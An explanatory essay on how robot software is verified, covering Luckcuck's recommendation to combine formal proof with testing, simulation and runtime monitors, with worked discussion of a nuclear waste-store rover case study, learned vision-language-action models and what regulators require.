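Luckcuck's advice assumes that the learned part of a robot is separate from the part that makes decisions, but in many recent robots the two are not separate. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into the robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, identifies the model RT-2 as a turning point. RT-2 treats a robot's actions like the tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model generates.

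In a robot like this, one network recognises the bicycle, decides what to do about it and steers, so there is no "bicycle" message between components for a governor to intercept and no symbolic decision-making program for a model checker to search. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) considers it infeasible to verify such models as a whole with current tools, because safety-relevant decisions are entangled with image and language processing. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) adds that the model does not represent the consequences of its actions and has no way to decline to act.

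Engineers can still put a check between the network's output and the motors. *Calibrated Predictive Safety* treats the network's output as a set of proposals and combines it with safety shields. This is close to Luckcuck's governor, except that the governor now has to check movements that don't come from a verified plan.

*Verifiable Foundation Models* instead divides the robot's software into two modules. The first processes the images and the instruction and produces a short numerical summary. The second uses this summary, along with readings whose meaning is clear, such as distances from a laser scanner, to choose the final action. The idea is that a robot may need vision and language to decide which object to approach, but distance readings are enough to tell whether moving forward would cause a collision. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the second module. This in effect recreates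 the separation that Luckcuck recommends, at least for rules about distance and position. The division would help less with a rule that a kitchen robot must not pour bleach into a saucepan, because a laser scanner can't tell bleach from water.

Another possibility is for the learned model to write a plan or program that other software can check before the robot moves. *LEAP* (2026) points out that the main kinds of robot policy built on large pretrained models lack such a step, so an invalid action is discovered only after it fails on the robot. One partial exception is Text2Motion, which checks whether a sequence of movements is geometrically possible. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) describes a model that generates structured policies people can read. The researchers had to check these by hand, and they call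 the lack of an automatic formal check a "verification gap". They suggest filling it with the kind of temporal-logic checking that Luckcuck's collaborators used on the Agent. This would suit Luckcuck's preference for decisions that engineers can inspect, provided the robot then follows the plan.

Luckcuck's "recipes" paper predates these robots, and his later papers discuss related questions without addressing them directly. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found that 31 of 181 studies applied formal methods to a learned component, in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a survey Luckcuck co-wrote. They believe that navigation and control increasingly rely on learning and call for formal frameworks to keep such robots safe, but they don't discuss what to do when one network runs the whole robot. In the 2026 rover paper, Luckcuck and colleagues judge that their contract method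 doesn't apply to "monolithic" systems, although the four examples they had found were mostly simple controllers for avoiding obstacles. For learned components inside a modular robot, they expect engineers will probably rely on testing.

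## Why combine proofs with testing and simulation?

Luckcuck wants engineers to use testing as well as proof, even where proof is possible, because each can find errors the other misses. In the pilotless aircraft study, model checking found a fuel error that simulated flights had missed, and the flight simulator revealed impossible turns that checking the model could not have found.

Tests miss errors because they only sample a robot's behaviour. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Sampling is least adequate when failures have to be very rare. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018), which Luckcuck co-wrote, gives a typical limit for catastrophic failures in aviation of one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by testing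 alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, would need more than 340 years.

Proof isn't enough on its own either. Fisher and colleagues argue that no finite model can represent the real world accurately, so a model checker cannot explore everything that might happen in it. They think autonomous systems need proofs about a simplified world, tests in a wide range of practical situations, and monitoring while the robot runs.

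### Different parts suit different methods

A robot combines hardware and software from several branches of engineering, each with its own ways of checking its work. In their 2018 paper, Farrell and colleagues suggest statistical analysis for a component that learns, testing for a vision component and model checking for the program that makes decisions. Luckcuck adds that some components have well-established informal checks. For a feedback controller, which keeps correcting the robot's motion, engineers check that its equations match the real machine, that the code simplifies them in valid ways and that the controller still works when the machine behaves a little differently than expected. Engineers would gain little by giving up these checks just to use one method throughout.

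Even a single manoeuvre can need several formal methods. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on driverless cars joining and leaving a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their driving. The researchers used one model checker for the cars' decisions, another for timing and a separate technique for reasoning about space. Checking the decisions might show that a car never starts to join without permission, but not whether it has time to finish.

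In their 2018 paper, Farrell and colleagues argue mainly for combining formal methods with each other, although they say that testing and simulation belong alongside them. They hoped for a common framework that could translate between methods, and proposed starting with ROS nodes by writing down what each node assumes and guarantees. The 2026 rover study does this, but more loosely than they had hoped. Its contracts guide how each node is checked, and engineers can choose any method, formal or not. Luckcuck and colleagues explain that a formal link between contract and method is "often difficult or impossible".

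Formal methods can also make physical testing safer. Early tests of a robot can endanger the people running them, so Luckcuck suggests a "logical barrier", a software limit on where the robot may go. Engineers can formally verify this barrier, which he thinks could give them enough confidence to begin field tests that would otherwise seem too risky.

### What a contract gives a tester

A tester has to know which results count as correct. Working this out is called the test oracle problem, and it is difficult for robots because people often describe the desired behaviour only loosely. A contract helps by stating that behaviour exactly. For example, the rover's Radiation Sensor must label a reading of 119 green, 120 and 249 orange, and 250 red. Testing those four values on the real node would catch the mistyped threshold imagined earlier, which the proof could not detect.

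Luckcuck and colleagues expect a skilled test engineer to be able to turn each guarantee into software tests or simulated scenarios. As with monitors, this reuse makes writing the specification more worthwhile. A contract specifies precisely what to check, but that can be the wrong thing. The rover's contract, for example, sends it home after an orange reading, although its requirements do not call for this. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a formal specification provides validation that "the 'right' properties are being verified".

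### How the team checked Localisation and Navigation

The rover team used formal methods on the Agent and the Radiation Sensor, and informal methods on the two nodes that estimate the rover's position and drive it.

The localisation node's contract requires it to output exactly one position. Luckcuck and colleagues considered testing this in simulation, but the simulated sensors always returned the same values at a given place, so the position estimate would have stayed steady however badly the node handled noise. They read the code instead and found that the node's message format allows only one position at a time.

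That is good evidence that the node meets its contract, but the contract requires very little. A node that always reported the rover at the door would satisfy it. The team accepts that a regulator might want more, and suggests driving a physical robot along several routes in a safe test area. Testers would check that the robot's position estimates settle within a set time, either on one position or on several that are acceptably close together.

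For Navigation, the team ran 47 simulated experiments. In each, a test program chose a random accessible place in the waste store, sent the rover there and compared the goal with the rover's true position in the simulator. The rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from the goal, with distances ranging from 8 to 43 centimetres.

The contract doesn't specify a tolerance. Read literally, it requires the exact coordinates, so the team had to decide whether an error of 21 centimetres counted as arriving. They had set the path-planning software to accept an error of up to 25 centimetres in each of the *x* and *y* directions, and they concluded that the node meets its contract.

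This conclusion has a problem that the average doesn't show. A rover that is 25 centimetres out in both directions is √(25² + 25²), or 35.4, centimetres from its goal, and the worst run ended well beyond that. If one move in 47 typically ends so far out, and moves are independent, about 23% of missions with 12 waypoints would include at least one such move. The true rate could be quite different, since one such failure in 47 runs is compatible with a rate of almost one in ten.

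Navigation may not have caused the error, because it relies on Localisation's estimate of the rover's position, whereas the test used the true position. If the estimate was wrong, Navigation may have met its contract even though the rover was not at the estimated position. The code review did not measure accuracy, so it would not have revealed this. An error of 43 centimetres may not matter if radiation varies little over that distance, but then someone should justify a wider tolerance.

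The paper also gives the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs varied, as 4 millimetres. This can't be right, because with 47 runs averaging 21.4 centimetres, the best and worst runs alone mean it must be at least 3.7 centimetres. Perhaps the team meant 4 centimetres. In that case, most of the other runs must have ended close to 21 centimetres from the goal, as the team says, and the 43-centimetre run was an outlier that deserves an explanation.

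### What a simple simulator can find

Simulation is cheaper and safer than field testing, but it is useful only if it reveals faults that matter in the field. As evidence that it can, Luckcuck cites *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues, 2017). He reports that a field test of a robot revealed 33 bugs, and that a low-fidelity simulation, with simplified physics and surroundings, could reproduce all but one.

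*Software testing of stand-alone systems*, from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes the bugs slightly differently, as a sample from the development history of a robot named Mana. The laboratory's researchers analysed each bug's trigger and effects, and most of the bugs did not depend on fine physical detail, so a simple simulator can trigger most of them once somebody knows what to look for. Finding an unknown bug is harder because the tester still has to think of the right scenario, which is why the aircraft's fuel error went unnoticed in simulation.

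A later experiment on Oz, an agricultural robot, is more convincing on this point because it compared simulated tests with the results of industrial field tests. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues (2020) found that simulation revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures. It also revealed a problem, confirmed by the manufacturer, that the field tests had missed. But the simulator could produce failures that would not happen in reality, so somebody has to check which are real.

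The same laboratory studied both robots, and the results are about software faults. They give no reason to trust a simulator about anything it leaves out, such as sensor noise, which was missing from the simulation of the rover's waste store.

### Checking the checks against each other

The rover team mostly checked each node in one way before the rover ran, and used monitors as a second check during the mission. In his 2021 paper, Luckcuck also points to Corroborative Verification and Validation, which applies several kinds of check to the same system. Engineers build formal and informal models of the system, such as a state model for a model checker and a 3D simulation, and examine the same requirements in each. When the results disagree, something is wrong with a model, a requirement or the robot, and the engineers have to find out which.

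In the aircraft study, comparing the model with the simulator was useful because the difference between their results led the team to the impossible turns. The correction improved the model, although its closest approach still differed from the simulator's by 109 feet.

A proof and a simulation can agree and both be wrong, because their models can share a mistake. If the formal model and the simulator both leave out the rover's battery, neither will show the rover running out of power. Physical trials can reveal this problem because the real rover runs on a battery.

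Combining these methods also takes work. Farrell and colleagues describe an earlier project that assessed one robot using model checking, tests generated from a model, and evaluation by users. The three worked at very different levels of detail, so their results were hard to combine. Fisher and colleagues say that how to keep models at different levels of detail consistent is an open question.

### What regulators need

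Certification is a legal judgement that a system is "safe enough" and its remaining risk acceptable. Fisher and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee safety. Regulators generally look at a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The evidence may cover the physics of the design and the maintenance procedures as well as the software. A proof about the decision-making program can support one part of this argument, but it does not show whether the wheels will hold up.

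Autonomy makes safety cases harder to write. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification often assumes engineers can identify a fixed list of hazards beforehand. A robot that makes its own decisions in changing surroundings may meet hazards not on the list. They conclude that greater autonomy calls for much stronger verification, especially formal verification, and for checks on whether the robot is still operating within the limits for which it was certified.

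Luckcuck led the work on RAIN Hub's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper written with staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Some nuclear sites and suppliers were already building autonomous systems, but there was no agreed standard for developing and assuring them. The group held workshops for researchers, businesses and the regulator. According to RAIN Hub's third-year report, the regulator's part in the drafting helped ensure that developers who follow the recommendations will produce evidence in a form the regulator can accept. This matters because a correct proof is of limited use to a developer if the inspector can't tell what it contributes to the safety case.

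The white paper sets out high-level principles for design, verification, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Like Luckcuck, it recommends concentrating formal verification on the most critical components, which fits how the rover team divided its effort.

These principles are not binding. In the slides *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (2022), Luckcuck describes a white paper as a basis for further consultation and discussion. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, where representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the same kind of problem. Two of Luckcuck's regular co-authors, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, helped organise it.

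### How often researchers combine formal methods

Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed in a survey published in 2025, 31 (17%) combined different formal methods, compared with 13% in the 2019 survey. Model checking was used in 130 of the papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Azaiez and colleagues had searched three databases for work from 2007 to 2024, then narrowed the 20,764 results by removing duplicates, filtering by keyword and reading the remaining papers.

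This is weak evidence of a trend. Azaiez and colleagues warn that comparing the surveys is "not straightforward" because the new one used broader search terms and different sources. The numbers are also small. If the 13% refers to the earlier survey's 63 core papers, that is about eight papers, and three more would have brought it to 17%.

The survey's search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have made all three look more common than they are. The team did not search the publisher Springer's database directly, so papers from Springer conferences could enter the survey only through Google Scholar, from which the team could export at most 999 results. The survey may well have missed relevant work as a result, since Farrell and colleagues' own 2018 paper appeared at a Springer conference on combining formal methods.

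More importantly, the 17% counts only combinations of formal methods. A project that model-checked a robot's decisions and tested its camera software would not count, although Luckcuck recommends this kind of mixture. The survey therefore doesn't show how many researchers or companies follow his advice.

### Objections to combining methods

The most serious difficulty is that the links between methods are often informal. In the rover study, a person has to translate each contract into the language of the chosen tool, and can lose part of its meaning. For example, the team verified the alternative Agent in the programming language Dafny. Its contract requires a move to the next waypoint after a safe inspection, but the printed Dafny condition requires only a move to some waypoint. A program that sent the rover from waypoint 7 back to waypoint 3 could satisfy that condition.

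Informal evidence also limits what the formal reasoning can establish. The team proved a property of the whole rover by chaining its contracts, but the proof depends on Navigation keeping its contract. The evidence for this is 47 runs, at least one of which ended outside the tolerance. Luckcuck and colleagues cannot yet calculate how much confidence such a mixture justifies, and they list this as future work. Until someone can, a safety case should probably state the evidence for each node separately, so that the proofs don't make the test results seem stronger than they are.

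Another objection is that combining methods adds complexity. Farrell and colleagues accept this and say that researchers have so far dealt with it mostly through theory, small case studies and prototype tools. The rover is itself a small case study, yet checking it took a program model checker, a hand proof, a simulator, a code review and a set of monitors. Few engineers are expert in all of these. A single method would be simpler, but the parts of a robot differ so much that some would be badly checked.

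The contract approach also doesn't suit every robot. Luckcuck and colleagues looked at 56 papers from their earlier survey and judged that it would apply to the systems in 20. Another 20 involved swarms or other systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules for chaining contracts can't yet handle.

Finally, engineers have little help in choosing methods. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there were no guidelines for developers, and Luckcuck still found little guidance in 2021. He offers his five recipes as a start. The rover study leaves the choice to whoever verifies each node, on the grounds that they are best placed to choose. That is reasonable for a specialist, but it won't help a robotics company that has never used formal methods.

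Some AI safety researchers hope that proof can do more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In his 2021 paper on robots, Luckcuck relies on similar components but expects less of them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to build a world model good enough to support strong guarantees, while Luckcuck assumes that the model will be wrong somewhere and wants to use tests and monitors to find the errors.
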